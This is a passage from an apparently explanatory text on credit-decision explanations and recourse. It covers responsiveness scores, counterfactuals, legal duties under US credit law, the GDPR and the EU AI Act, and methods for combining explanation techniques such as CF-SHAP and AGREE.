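Suppose a bank starts every applicant at 100 points. It takes off 35 points for a recorded bankruptcy and one for each £1,000 of unsecured debt, and approves anyone with at least 60. An applicant with a recorded bankruptcy and £10,000 of unsecured debt has 100 − 35 − 10 = 55 points, so the bank refuses the application.

The applicant needs to know the main reasons to understand the refusal. An attribution that uses someone with no bankruptcy and no debts as the baseline assigns −35 to the bankruptcy and −10 to the debts, which is a fair account of how the applicant ended up with a score of 55.

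To correct an error, they need to see the data the bank used. If the bankruptcy belongs to somebody else with the same name, the right total is 90 and the bank should have approved the loan. An attribution can help them choose which entries to check first, but they have to see the entry itself to find the mistake. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns an Austrian customer who had trouble getting the information she needed for such a check. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. Yet the information the agency later gave her, including a score, showed very good credit standing. This explanation didn't match the decision, so she couldn't check it for mistakes.

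To contest discrimination, an applicant needs to know whether the model used race, sex or age, or a proxy for them. A counterfactual can reveal direct use of these traits, as it did with race in Wachter and colleagues' law-student example. But a single person's explanation rarely reveals a proxy, because detecting one requires comparing how the bank treats different groups.

To qualify next time, the applicant needs a change that is within their power and would work. Here they could repay £5,000 of debt, which would bring them to exactly 60 points.

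The last aim conflicts with the two before it. Advice about the future should leave out anything the applicant can't change, such as their age or a past bankruptcy. But a wrong date of birth is still an error worth correcting, and discrimination law is mostly about features people can't change.

### Responsiveness scores

When a refusal letter lists the top SHAP or LIME features but changing them wouldn't get the person approved, Cheon and colleagues call the result "reasons without recourse". They propose choosing features by their responsiveness score instead, which is the share of feasible changes to one feature that would give the person the decision they want:

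$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x') = \text{approve}\big].$$

R_j(x) is the set of reachable points, meaning every version of person x that could result from changing feature j. The sum counts how many of them the model approves.

Someone has to specify which changes are feasible. Applicants can't choose their age, a count of late payments has to be a whole number, and a person without a savings account can't have a savings balance. Some features also change together. For example, an applicant who adds two years of account history also gets two years older, so a feasible change has to include both.

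In Cheon and colleagues' small example, a model refuses a 24-year-old who has three loans and no guarantor.

| Change | Loans | Guarantor | Age | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | no | 24 | refuse |
| repay one loan | 2 | no | 24 | approve |
| repay two loans | 1 | no | 24 | refuse |
| repay all three | 0 | no | 24 | approve |
| find a guarantor | 3 | yes | 24 | approve |

Two of the three possible changes to the number of loans succeed, so this feature scores 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor succeeds, so it scores 1. Age has no feasible changes and scores 0. A letter that can name features but not amounts should therefore list the guarantor first, since someone who reads only "number of loans" might repay two of them and be refused again.

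Cheon and colleagues calculate the scores in two ways. If the features take a limited number of values, a program can list every reachable point. For each new value of the chosen feature, it searches for the smallest set of accompanying changes that obeys all the rules, records the result, excludes it and searches again until none is left. For continuous features, the program draws random changes and keeps the feasible ones. The experiments used 500 per feature, which is enough to detect most useful features. If only 1% of changes worked, the chance of all 500 failing would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%.

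The reachable points don't depend on the model, so a lender can compute them once, test several candidate models on them, and see before launch how many people each model would leave without a way to qualify.

#### When every score is zero

If all of a person's features score 0, either nothing they can do will help or they have to change several features together. In the first loan example, the applicant with no regular income, no savings and no repaid loan can't reach 0.5 with any single change, but can by gaining both a regular income and savings.

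Cheon and colleagues illustrate the first position with a constructed dataset that has two features, being 60 or over and having savings of at least 60,000. Among the under-60s, most people with these savings repaid their loans and most people without them didn't. Among the over-60s, most people defaulted either way. The most accurate model therefore refuses everyone aged 60 or over. With the whole dataset as the baseline, SHAP gives a 65-year-old without savings −0.125 each for age and savings. Someone given this explanation would naturally start saving, but the model would still refuse them.

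#### What the number depends on

The score treats all feasible changes as equally likely, so it depends on the range of values someone chose to count as feasible. Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and needs £100,000 to qualify. If feasible incomes run up to £150,000, income scores 50/120, or 0.42. If they run up to £1 million, it scores 900/970, or 0.93, although the applicant is no closer to qualifying.

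Cheon and colleagues describe a score calculated from loose limits as an upper bound on the true responsiveness, but the true responsiveness can be higher because tighter limits can exclude failures as well as successes. If the 24-year-old can afford to repay only one loan, the score for loans rises from 2/3 to 1. A score of 0 is safer because if every change within loose limits fails, so does every change within tighter limits. The scores are therefore more reliable for ruling features out than for ranking the rest.

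### What happened on real credit data

Cheon and colleagues published their experiments in 2024 and presented them at the ICLR conference in 2025. They trained three kinds of model on three public credit datasets. One of these, HELOC, holds 5,842 records about home-equity credit lines. The models were logistic regression and two ensembles of decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost. Of the people each model refused, these shares could and couldn't change the outcome:

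| Data and model | No recourse | One change is enough | Several changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, logistic regression | 22.2% | 41.0% | 36.8% |
| HELOC, random forest | 31.3% | 31.7% | 37.0% |
| HELOC, XGBoost | 53.1% | 25.3% | 21.6% |
| German credit, logistic regression | 7.4% | 74.2% | 18.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 15.6% | 72.4% | 12.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 0.2% | 93.2% | 6.6% |

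On the HELOC dataset, logistic regression and XGBoost rejected almost the same share of applicants, 56.1% and 57.0%. But XGBoost left more than twice as many applicants with no recourse, so the choice of model can matter more to a rejected applicant than the choice of explanation.

Next, Cheon and colleagues gave every refused person the four features with the highest LIME or SHAP scores, because US regulators recommend giving four reasons. As a simple fix, they also tried removing the features that nobody can change before choosing the top four. The figures below are for logistic regression and show the share of letters that listed no responsive feature. The last column is the lowest share that any list could achieve, since some people have no single feature that would help.

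| Data | LIME | LIME, filtered | SHAP | SHAP, filtered | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 92.7% | 76.8% | 77.3% | 70.3% | 59.0% |
| German credit | 91.7% | 59.4% | 100% | 65.1% | 25.8% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 65.5% | 56.0% | 46.8% | 33.1% | 27.6% |

SHAP's result on HELOC looks less extreme in light of the last column. Among the 41.0% of people whom one change could help, SHAP named at least one useful feature for 55% and LIME for 18%. Both rates are still poor for letters that are supposed to help people.

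Filtering made little difference to SHAP on HELOC, where people can in principle change 31 of the 43 features. The main problem there was that changing those features didn't change the decision. Filtering helped more on the German data, where people can change only 9 of the 36 features, but well over half of those letters still contained nothing useful. A feature that people in general can change may not help the person reading the letter, and a filter can't detect that.

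Lists chosen by responsiveness score contained only responsive features, but this was guaranteed because the test measures the same property the score uses to select features. On HELOC, only 0.2% of SHAP's lists met this standard, even after filtering. The comparison is also a little unfair to SHAP, because it always named four features, while people with any responsive features had 2.3 on average. Nobody received these letters, so the experiment doesn't show how many more applicants would succeed.

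#### Features without directions or amounts

Even a responsive feature can mislead someone who doesn't know how to change it. Cheon and colleagues tested this on 23,459 people whom an XGBoost model had refused in a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset with continuous features. One applicant was using 99% of their available credit. The model would approve them if they cut this to below 50.4%, or to between 65.1% and 67.7%. They would therefore get the loan if they cut it to 66%, but not if they made the greater effort of cutting it to 55%.

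Another applicant had a monthly income of 4,100 and could get approval only by earning at least 581 less. Income appeared in 48.1% of SHAP explanations, but changing income alone could change the decision in only about a fifth of those cases. Fewer than 7% of LIME and SHAP explanations named even one feature that could change the decision by itself, would keep doing so past some threshold, and had to move in the direction people would expect.

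A lender who finds that a model gives higher scores for lower incomes should probably fix the model before advising anyone. The lender could train a model whose score never falls as income rises, or use a stricter version of the responsiveness score to find such cases and print the range of values that would change the decision.

### What a counterfactual leaves out

A counterfactual explanation supplies the missing information about which way an input must change and by how much. In the points example, the nearest counterfactual is repaying £5,000 of debt. It doesn't mention the bankruptcy, which took off seven times as many points as that repayment would restore. If the bankruptcy record is wrong, an applicant who gets only the counterfactual will repay £5,000 to make up for someone else's mistake.

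In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan identify four assumptions behind advice on how to get a decision changed. The first is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Someone who needs two more years at their current address can only wait. The second is that the spread of the training data shows how hard different changes are relative to each other. The distance measures in most counterfactual searches assume this, but the spread of incomes in a population is a poor guide to how easily one nurse can get a raise. The third is that the features matter only for this decision. Taking a second job might win the loan but force the applicant to drop an evening course. The fourth is that the model will be the same when the applicant comes back.

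A method that returns only one route to approval also chooses for the applicant. In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) imagine two refused applicants with similar finances. One learns that a salary 10,000 higher would be enough, while the other is told only to add a co-signer and improve their credit score. Ezzeddine and colleagues take this difference as a sign of bias. It can be, particularly if one group keeps getting the harder advice, but it need not be, because Fokkema and colleagues proved that for some models no method can give advice that both works and is robust. If both routes are open to both applicants, showing them both removes most of the unfairness.

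#### Changes that cause other changes

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argued in 2021 that recourse should look for the action that takes the least effort, rather than the closest input that would get a different decision, because acting on one feature can change others.

Suppose a bank approves applicants if income plus twice their savings comes to at least 70, in thousands of pounds. An applicant earns 30 and has savings of 12, so they score 54. If the features are independent, they need to earn 16 more. But suppose people's savings S depend on their income I through the equation S = 0.3I + u, where u stands for everything else that affects savings. A causal calculation then has three steps:

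1. Work out this person's u from their current figures: 12 − 0.3 × 30 = 3.
2. Set their income to a new value, say 40.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on income. Savings become 0.3 × 40 + 3 = 15.

The new score is 40 + 2 × 15 = 70, so a raise of 10 is enough. Ignoring the causal link would have made the advice 60% more demanding than necessary. Ignoring causal links can also make advice fail. If the applicant changes employers to get the raise and the bank counts years in the current job, the move increases their income but resets that count.

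The equation is the weak point because lenders seldom know how features affect one another. Cheon and colleagues note that assumptions about these effects are hard to check for any particular person. A wrong causal model could produce advice that looks easier to follow but doesn't work.

### What one particular person can change

Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, add that a change most people can make may be impossible for the applicant in question. Someone who cares for a relative may be unable to work more hours, and someone buying a car for work may be unable to borrow less. They distinguish hard limits, which are features a person can't change at all, from soft ones, which make a change more difficult. They would ask people about both before calculating any advice. An applicant could simply cross out features, rank the remaining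 ones by difficulty or give each a difficulty score. The search then becomes

$$\arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{F}_u} \; \sum_i w_{u,i}\,\text{cost}_i(A) \quad \text{such that} \quad h(x^{\text{CF}}) \neq h(x) \;\text{ and }\; x^{\text{CF}} \text{ is plausible}.$$

Here A is an action, F_u is the set of actions open to person u, and the weight w is larger for features that u finds harder to change. The decision rule is h, and x^CF is the person's profile after the action and all its consequences.

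Budde and colleagues tested this on artificial applicants modelled on the German credit data, for whom they knew all the causal relations. Applicants could change at most four features: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. The researchers randomly barred each person from changing some of these. They compared a slow grid search that used the true causal relations with a neural network trained to give advice quickly. The search accepted only plausible profiles, meaning those at least as likely in the data as the person's present one, while the network favoured plausible profiles but did not require them.

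| Features the person can change | Grid search: advice works | Network: advice works | Network: result is plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

When applicants could change only two features, the grid search found no recommendation for almost half of them. The network kept its success rate up by recommending increasingly unusual profiles. The search's plausibility requirement is strict, since a move from a common level of savings to a less common one can fail it even if many people have that much. When Budde and colleagues dropped this requirement, the search succeeded more often, but its success rate still fell as applicants had fewer features they could change.

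Soft limits did less damage. When applicants ranked the four features by difficulty, the network recommended the least preferred change to about 3% of them, down from 85% when it ignored the rankings. But plausibility still fell, from 88.6% to 53.2%. A ranking also doesn't show whether someone would hate a change or can't make it, so the interface has to include questions about both.

These tests gave applicants random limits instead of asking real people about theirs, so the percentages don't predict how many bank customers lack options. But it is hard to avoid the conclusion that estimates of recourse are too optimistic whenever they assume people can change whatever is changeable in principle. That includes the HELOC figures, so the 22.2% with no recourse is a minimum.

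Ignoring personal limits can also hide unfairness. In one simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so it was unrelated to applicants' finances. They then let most white applicants change mainly their income and savings, and most others change mainly the loan's size and length. The groups received advice that differed in plausibility and in the effort it required. An auditor who assumed that everyone had the same options would have missed this source of unfairness. Budde and colleagues suggest that governments or other third parties may have to help people for whom no feasible advice exists, since better software can't give them new options.

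### A combined explanation for one applicant

These limits support giving a refused applicant four things together: the main reasons, the features that would help, a concrete action, and a warning if no action would work. For the applicant with 55 points, the letter could contain the following:

- **Reasons.** The bank took off 35 points for a bankruptcy on record and 10 for debts of £10,000. If either entry is wrong, the applicant should tell the bank.
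- **Responsive features.** Debt is the only feature that would help by itself.
- **Action.** With debts of £5,000 or less and nothing else changed, the applicant would reach 60 points.
- **Warning.** This applicant doesn't need one. If the bankruptcy cost 45 points, repaying all the debt would bring the total only to 55, and the letter should say that no repayment would be enough while the bankruptcy stays on record.

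The reasons in the letter are meant to help the applicant understand the decision and find errors, and they should include features that nobody can change. An attribution method can supply these reasons, as long as the letter states what the method compared the applicant with. An applicant who suspects discrimination may need more information than a letter can contain, but a reason such as age at least gives them something to take to a regulator.

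Knowing which features are responsive gives applicants more options. From a single counterfactual, the 24-year-old might learn that finding a guarantor would work, while the scores show that repaying one loan would also work. It's less clear that applicants should see the scores themselves. In the points example, debt scores 0.6 because six of the ten possible repayments in whole thousands lead to approval. "Debts of £5,000 or less" gives the applicant everything useful in that number and is easier to act on. The bank could use the scores to select features and then print the values that work.

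The action specifies how much to change each feature. People who have to change several features at once need this information, because their responsiveness scores are all zero. On the HELOC dataset with logistic regression, they made up 36.8% of those refused.

The warning prevents wasted effort. Cheon and colleagues go further and suggest withholding explanations from people with no recourse, while alerting developers or regulators. The alerts are sensible, but withholding the reasons would be a mistake. People whom the model will refuse whatever they do have the greatest need to find out whether the data are wrong or the rule is unlawful. A combined explanation can give them the reasons without implying that they could get a different result by changing their behaviour.

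An explanation could also include changes that make no difference. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026), in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse*, sort features into those that would reverse a decision, those that currently wouldn't, and those that are irrelevant to it. They consider applicants who at first give a bank only basic information. A feature that can't help yet may become useful once the bank knows something else, so an applicant's best next step may be to send another document instead of changing anything. On seven public datasets, their method needed fewer features than existing methods while predicting about as accurately.

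#### The cost of telling people more

In the points example, the reasons in the letter reveal two of the bank's weights, and the action reveals a point where refusal turns into approval. If enough applicants compared letters, they could reconstruct the scoring rule. Barocas and colleagues saw a direct conflict between making such explanations useful and keeping the model secret.

People can also use precise advice to game the model. An applicant who knows the £5,000 limit might move debt to a relative for a month, which changes the record without reducing the risk. Galwaduge and Samarabandu argue that people have less room to do this if the model relies on features that really bear on the outcome. A lender's fear of gaming is therefore partly a reason to doubt its own model, because the features are poor measures of risk if applicants can reach the threshold without becoming any safer to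 lend to.

There are drawbacks for applicants too. To get advice that fits their circumstances, they have to describe those circumstances to the lender, and some will reasonably not want to. A longer letter takes more time to read and gives the lender more choice about what to emphasise, which it may use for its own convenience. The calculations can also be slow. Budde and colleagues' grid search took more than two hours to advise all the test applicants with three or four changeable features, though their trained network took about ten minutes.

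The advice is also worth little if the bank changes its model before the applicant returns. The bank could promise to honour the advice for a fixed period, such as a year, but it would then have to approve some loans that its newer model would reject.

### What the law requires

None of the main legal duties in the United States or the European Union requires this whole combination. These duties differ mostly in which of the applicant's aims they protect.

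#### Principal reasons in US credit law

For about half a century, US lenders have had to tell refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the regulation that implements it, the reasons must also be specific, so a lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A typical reason is that the applicant's credit card balances are too high compared with the cards' limits.

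According to Cheon and colleagues, these notices are meant to reveal discrimination, expose errors and help people qualify later. But lenders have to state only why they refused, not what would change the decision. The top four SHAP features may be a reasonable attempt at explaining the refusal, but on HELOC they usually failed to show what would change it.

#### The EU Court of Justice on automated decisions

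The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a fully automated decision about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In February 2025, in the Dun & Bradstreet case (C-203/22), the EU's Court of Justice held that it does, and that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data to reach the result.

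The main purpose of an explanation, according to the judgment, is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the credit agency should at least disclose the customer's data, the formula and the value it gave her for each factor. The Court of Justice agreed that she needed a real explanation, but held that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

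The judgment comes close to recommending counterfactuals. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on the case, reports that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. The word "could" leaves companies free to explain in another way. Such an explanation also isn't quite advice, since a company could describe how a different age would have affected the score, and people can't change their age.

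The court ruled that a company that wants to protect trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. A national law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. This procedure makes disclosure much less harmful to the company, because an official can check its explanation against the model without publishing the model.

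The right covers only fully automated decisions, but a credit score can itself count as one. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, the court had ruled in 2023 that a score counts when another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make a contract with the person.

#### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III and affects the person significantly and, in their view, adversely. Whoever uses the system, such as a bank, must provide the explanation. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as *New application dates for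 high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing association Leaseurope, notes.

Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. In lending, it therefore adds most where an employee makes the final decision with a model's help and the GDPR right doesn't apply.

Article 86's starting date has become unclear. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for both Article 86 and the main rules on high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amended EU AI Act's *Article 113* postpones the first three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which isn't postponed, so on a plain reading it has applied since August.

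However, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, it has no high-risk system and owes nobody an explanation under Article 86. A customer could reply that the article refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that lawmakers who postponed other provisions would have named Article 86 if they had meant to postpone it too. The customer's reading seems to fit the text better, but a cautious applicant would rely on the GDPR for now where it covers their case.

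| | US credit law | GDPR after C-203/22 | EU AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | refusals of credit, with or without a model | fully automated decisions with serious effects | decisions based on a listed high-risk system |
| Required content | specific principal reasons | how the company actually used the person's data | the system's role and the decision's main elements |
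| Counterfactual | not required | "could" be appropriate | not mentioned |
| Warning that nothing would help | not required | not required | not mentioned |
| Status in December 2026 | in force | in force | applies since 2 August 2026 on a plain reading, but disputable until 2 December 2027 |

All three rules mainly concern the decision already made, so a bank can probably comply with them and still leave an applicant with no idea how to qualify. A rule aimed at that problem could require lenders to test the reasons they list and mark the ones the applicant could act on. On data like HELOC's, many letters would then contain no marked reasons, and both the applicant and the regulator could see that.

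## Ways to combine explanation methods

The letter to the refused applicant with 55 points presented several explanations side by side, each unchanged. Researchers have also combined explanations more closely by turning counterfactuals into feature scores, using feature scores to find counterfactuals, merging several attributions into one, and writing software that selects which explanation to show next. These techniques differ considerably in how much of the original explanations the reader sees.

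### Feature scores made from counterfactuals

Mothilal and Tan's technique uses a counterfactual search such as DiCE to produce a set of counterfactuals for a model's decision about a person. A feature's score is the share of counterfactuals in which its value has changed. Mothilal and Tan repeat this for sets of different sizes, typically one to eight counterfactuals, and average the results. They reason that a feature that often has to change is often necessary for the decision.

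Take the approved loan applicant, who has a regular income, savings and a repaid loan, and suppose the search returns four of the five refused applicants in the loan table:

| Counterfactual (income, savings, repaid loan) | Income changed | Savings changed | Repaid loan changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | yes | no | no |
| (1, 0, 0) | no | yes | yes |
| (0, 0, 1) | yes | yes | no |
| (0, 1, 0) | yes | no | yes |
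| **Score** | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Income ranks first, as it does with SHAP, but by a much smaller margin. One reason is that the last two counterfactuals include unnecessary changes. The applicant in (0, 0, 1) has lost both income and savings, although losing income was enough. If we undo such changes, only (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0) remain, and all three features score 1/2. If we request a single counterfactual, the nearest one gives income a score of 1 and the others 0. Income's score is therefore 1, 1/2 or 3/4, depending on how many counterfactuals we request and whether we undo their unnecessary changes. Averaging over several set sizes makes this dependence harder to see but doesn't remove it.

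The scores also don't show that savings and the repaid loan have to change together. Someone who sees a score of 1/2 for savings can't tell that losing the savings alone would make no difference.

The choice of search also affects which features rank highest. On the German credit data, the maximum credit amount ranked first in the scores that Mothilal and Tan built from Wachter and colleagues' method, but LIME ranked it 16th and it wasn't among DiCE's usual top two.

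Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) object in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* that a feature the model ignores can get a high score because it's correlated with one the model uses. They accept that a medical researcher might want such scores, but an applicant wants to know why this particular model refused them.

DiCE can produce the same fault without any correlation. Suppose the bank also records whether an application arrived online, but its rule ignores this. Because DiCE rewards variety, changing the ignored feature in one of two counterfactuals can improve its objective. With the settings Mothilal and Tan used (λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1), the change adds 0.0625 to the distance penalty and about 0.077 to the reward for variety, so the best pair includes it. The way the application arrived then scores 1/2, the same as income. Undoing unnecessary changes before counting would fix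 this.

### Counterfactuals as the baseline for SHAP

SHAP compares a person with a baseline, and Albini and colleagues argue that the usual baselines suit a refused applicant badly. An average customer may own a house and have held an account for twenty years. An applicant with a new account and no mortgage learns more from a comparison with similar people whom the bank approved. Their method, CF-SHAP, makes that comparison in three steps:

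1. Find the 100 people in the training data who are most like the applicant but got the other prediction.
2. Calculate Shapley values with those 100 people as the baseline.
3. Give each feature an arrow, which points up if the 100 people have a higher average value than the applicant and down if they have a lower one.

In symbols, the arrow for feature i is

$$\tau_i = \text{sgn}\big(\mathbb{E}[x'_i] - x_i\big),$$

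where x is the applicant and x′ is a random member of the 100. The arrow supplies the direction that an ordinary Shapley value lacks.

In the points example, the applicant loses 35 points for a bankruptcy and 10 for £10,000 of debt. Suppose we calculate the new baseline from four neighbours instead of 100. Two have a bankruptcy, with debts of £3,000 and £5,000, and two have no bankruptcy, with debts of £10,000 and £14,000, so the average is half a bankruptcy and £8,000 of debt. CF-SHAP therefore gives the bankruptcy −35 × (1 − 0.5) = −17.5 points and the debt −(10 − 8) = −2, with a downward arrow for each.

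The bankruptcy gets the larger number, but the applicant can't change it. We could restrict the neighbours to approved customers who also have a bankruptcy. Their average debt is £4,000, so the debt now gets −6 and the bankruptcy gets 0. This is better advice, but an applicant whose record contains someone else's bankruptcy would no longer see it among the reasons. A single list has to favour either giving useful advice or showing the applicant what counted against them.

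Averaging can also make an arrow point the wrong way. The profile-picture website accepts pictures when x² is at least 1, so a user at x = 0.1 can go up to 1 or down to −1. If the neighbours are split evenly between those two values, their average is 0 and the arrow points down toward −1, even though 1 is closer.

Albini and colleagues tested CF-SHAP with XGBoost models on HELOC, Lending Club loans and a dataset of wine ratings. They used a simulated user instead of human participants. The simulated user changed the top few features in the direction of the explanation's arrows, in random proportions, until the prediction changed. They measured the total change in percentiles, so moving from the median income to the 60th percentile counted as 0.1. On all three datasets, CF-SHAP led to the smaller total change more often than SHAP did with any of three standard baselines. Its advantage tended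 to grow when the user could change more features. CF-SHAP took less than three milliseconds per case.

The comparison mixes two improvements, though. CF-SHAP used arrows calculated for each person, while the other methods used one set for everybody, based on how each feature correlated with the outcome in the training data. Some of CF-SHAP's advantage may therefore come from the better arrows rather than the Shapley values. Giving every method the same personal arrows would have settled this.

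### Attributions as a guide to counterfactuals

Conversely, an attribution can be used to choose where a search for a counterfactual starts. This helps most when a model has thousands of yes-or-no features, such as the words in a document or the films a person has watched. *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that guessed users' gender from their films. For one user with 34 films, checking every combination to find the smallest set whose removal would stop the model from predicting "male" took almost two hours and produced a set of six.

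The shortcuts LIME-C and SHAP-C start with a LIME or SHAP ranking of features. They remove features one at a time, from the top of the ranking down, and run the model after each removal. They stop when the decision changes or they have removed 30 features. The output is a set of features, and the ranking is used only to find it.

Ramon and colleagues compared both shortcuts, LIME-C and SHAP-C, on 13 datasets with an earlier search that extends whichever set of features has moved the score furthest so far. The earlier search was usually faster, but it failed to find a counterfactual for some nonlinear models. LIME-C and SHAP-C had low, stable running times and found reasonable sets, though not always the best ones. SHAP-C had trouble when one class was very rare, so Ramon and colleagues favour LIME-C as the alternative to the earlier search.

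A poor ranking produces a set with unnecessary features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues' rule gives a "yes" when the score A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃ is at least 1. The Shapley values of the score are 6 for A₁, 6 for A₂ and 10 for A₃, so SHAP-C removes A₃ first. The score falls from 22 to 2, which is still a "yes". Removing A₁ lowers it to 1, also a "yes", and the decision changes only when A₂ is removed too. SHAP-C therefore reports all three features, although A₃ has no influence on the decision. A final pass that puts features back one at a time would show that A₃ is unnecessary, because the decision stays "no" when A₃ is restored.

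Later methods apply the same idea to tables of data. *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (Pirie, 2025) describes one called DisCERN, which starts from a similar person who got the other decision and uses an attribution to decide which features to change first.

### Averaging several attributions

An analyst with six attributions can average them into one. This is good practice when all six are noisy estimates of the same number. For example, if five runs of SHAP differ only because each drew its own random background sample, their average has a fifth of the error variance of a single run. Alice, whose top three reasons changed completely between two runs, would benefit from averaging.

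Averaging explanations fails when they measure different things. At Bank B, a customer's score rises with each of the first three credit cards and falls with each one after that. For an applicant with four cards, SHAP assigns the cards a contribution of 0.4, relative to a baseline of no cards, while the slope at four cards is −0.2. The average is 0.1, which is neither the contribution of the four cards nor the effect of a fifth. Because the average is positive, an applicant who relied on it might get another card, which would lower their score.

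LIME and SHAP fall between these cases, since both measure a feature's contribution but define it differently. Averaging their two lists for the invented loan refusal from the discussion of agreement measures gives:

| Feature | LIME | SHAP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| Debt | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| Age | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Past bankruptcy | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 |

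Both explainers ranked the bankruptcy first, but the average ranks it last. Pirie describes an alternative by Roy and colleagues, which reports only the top features that have the same sign in both lists. Applied to the top three features here, it would report only savings. With either approach, the reader would not learn that the two explainers disagree about the bankruptcy, which an analyst should look into first.

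#### Weighting by robustness

Pirie's own method, AGREE, gives more weight to more robust explainers. To explain a case, it first finds the nearest case with the other prediction. It then finds the case closest to that one that shares the original's prediction, and creates a series of artificial cases leading from the original to it. As these cases become less like the original, a robust explainer's explanations should change at a similar rate. AGREE measures how closely the change in explanations matches the change in cases, converts the result into a weight for each explainer, and takes the weighted average of their explanations.

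In a test on 50 cases, the path through real neighbours produced artificial cases that looked more like the real data than those made by the usual method of adding random noise. The evidence for the weights is weaker. Pirie compared ways of merging explanations by how well they tracked the model's behaviour, and the weighted average and the plain average both did better than the median and the single most robust explanation. The two averages performed similarly when the explainers were equally robust. Pirie reports that AGREE also worked well on oil and gas data, where reducing disagreement helped to identify false alarms.

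Robustness is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. If a small change in income moves someone past a point where the model's slope changes sharply, a correct explanation may have to change abruptly too. AGREE would then give less weight to the accurate explainer.

#### Merging counterfactuals

Pirie also merges counterfactuals, partly to prevent "fairwashing", in which a company picks whichever explanation hides its model's bias. Pirie's EnsembleMCF technique collects counterfactuals from several methods and ranks them by closeness to the original, number of changes and agreement with the rest. GeneticMCF searches for new ones. On five health and finance datasets, EnsembleMCF improved agreement without requiring more or larger changes. GeneticMCF found smaller changes but had difficulty improving agreement.

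Ranking whole counterfactuals is much safer than averaging them. The profile-picture website accepts the values 1 and −1 but rejects their average, 0. But even a good ranking discards options. If one method suggests repaying a loan and another suggests finding a guarantor, an applicant loses nothing by hearing both. Requiring the company to show every counterfactual would also make fairwashing harder, and the counterfactuals wouldn't have to agree.

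### Training a model so that explainers agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, leave the explainers alone and change the model. They train a neural network to be accurate and, at the same time, to make two explainers agree about it. The training minimises

$$L = (1 - \lambda)\,\ell_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\big[\mu\, s(E_1, E_2) + (1 - \mu)\, p(E_1, E_2)\big].$$

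The first term measures the network's prediction errors. E₁ and E₂ are the two attributions, s is the correlation between their rankings, and p is the correlation between their raw numbers. The loss includes both because two lists can have nearly identical numbers in a different order, or the same order with very different numbers. Raising λ puts more weight on agreement. (The formula in the paper adds the correlations, but they need a minus sign for training to reward agreement.)

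Schwarzschild and colleagues chose gradients and integrated gradients for E₁ and E₂. On the California Housing data, the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME also rose, from 56% to 79%, even though neither was used in the training. On the Electricity dataset, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and the networks remained more accurate than a linear model on all three datasets.

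Schwarzschild and colleagues tested whether the explainers agreed only because their output had become meaningless. They added random features with no predictive value and measured how often an explainer ranked one among its top five. On the Electricity data, LIME did so in 11.8% of cases after ordinary training and 9.1% after consensus training. For SmoothGrad on the Bank Marketing data, the figure fell from 43.1% to below 1%. These drops indicate that the output had not become meaningless.

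The improved agreement probably comes in part from simpler models. Gradients and integrated gradients measure slopes, which are the same everywhere in a linear model, and the networks became more nearly linear as λ rose. But this doesn't fully explain the improvement, because a standard penalty on large weights made the networks more linear by a similar amount and hardly improved agreement.

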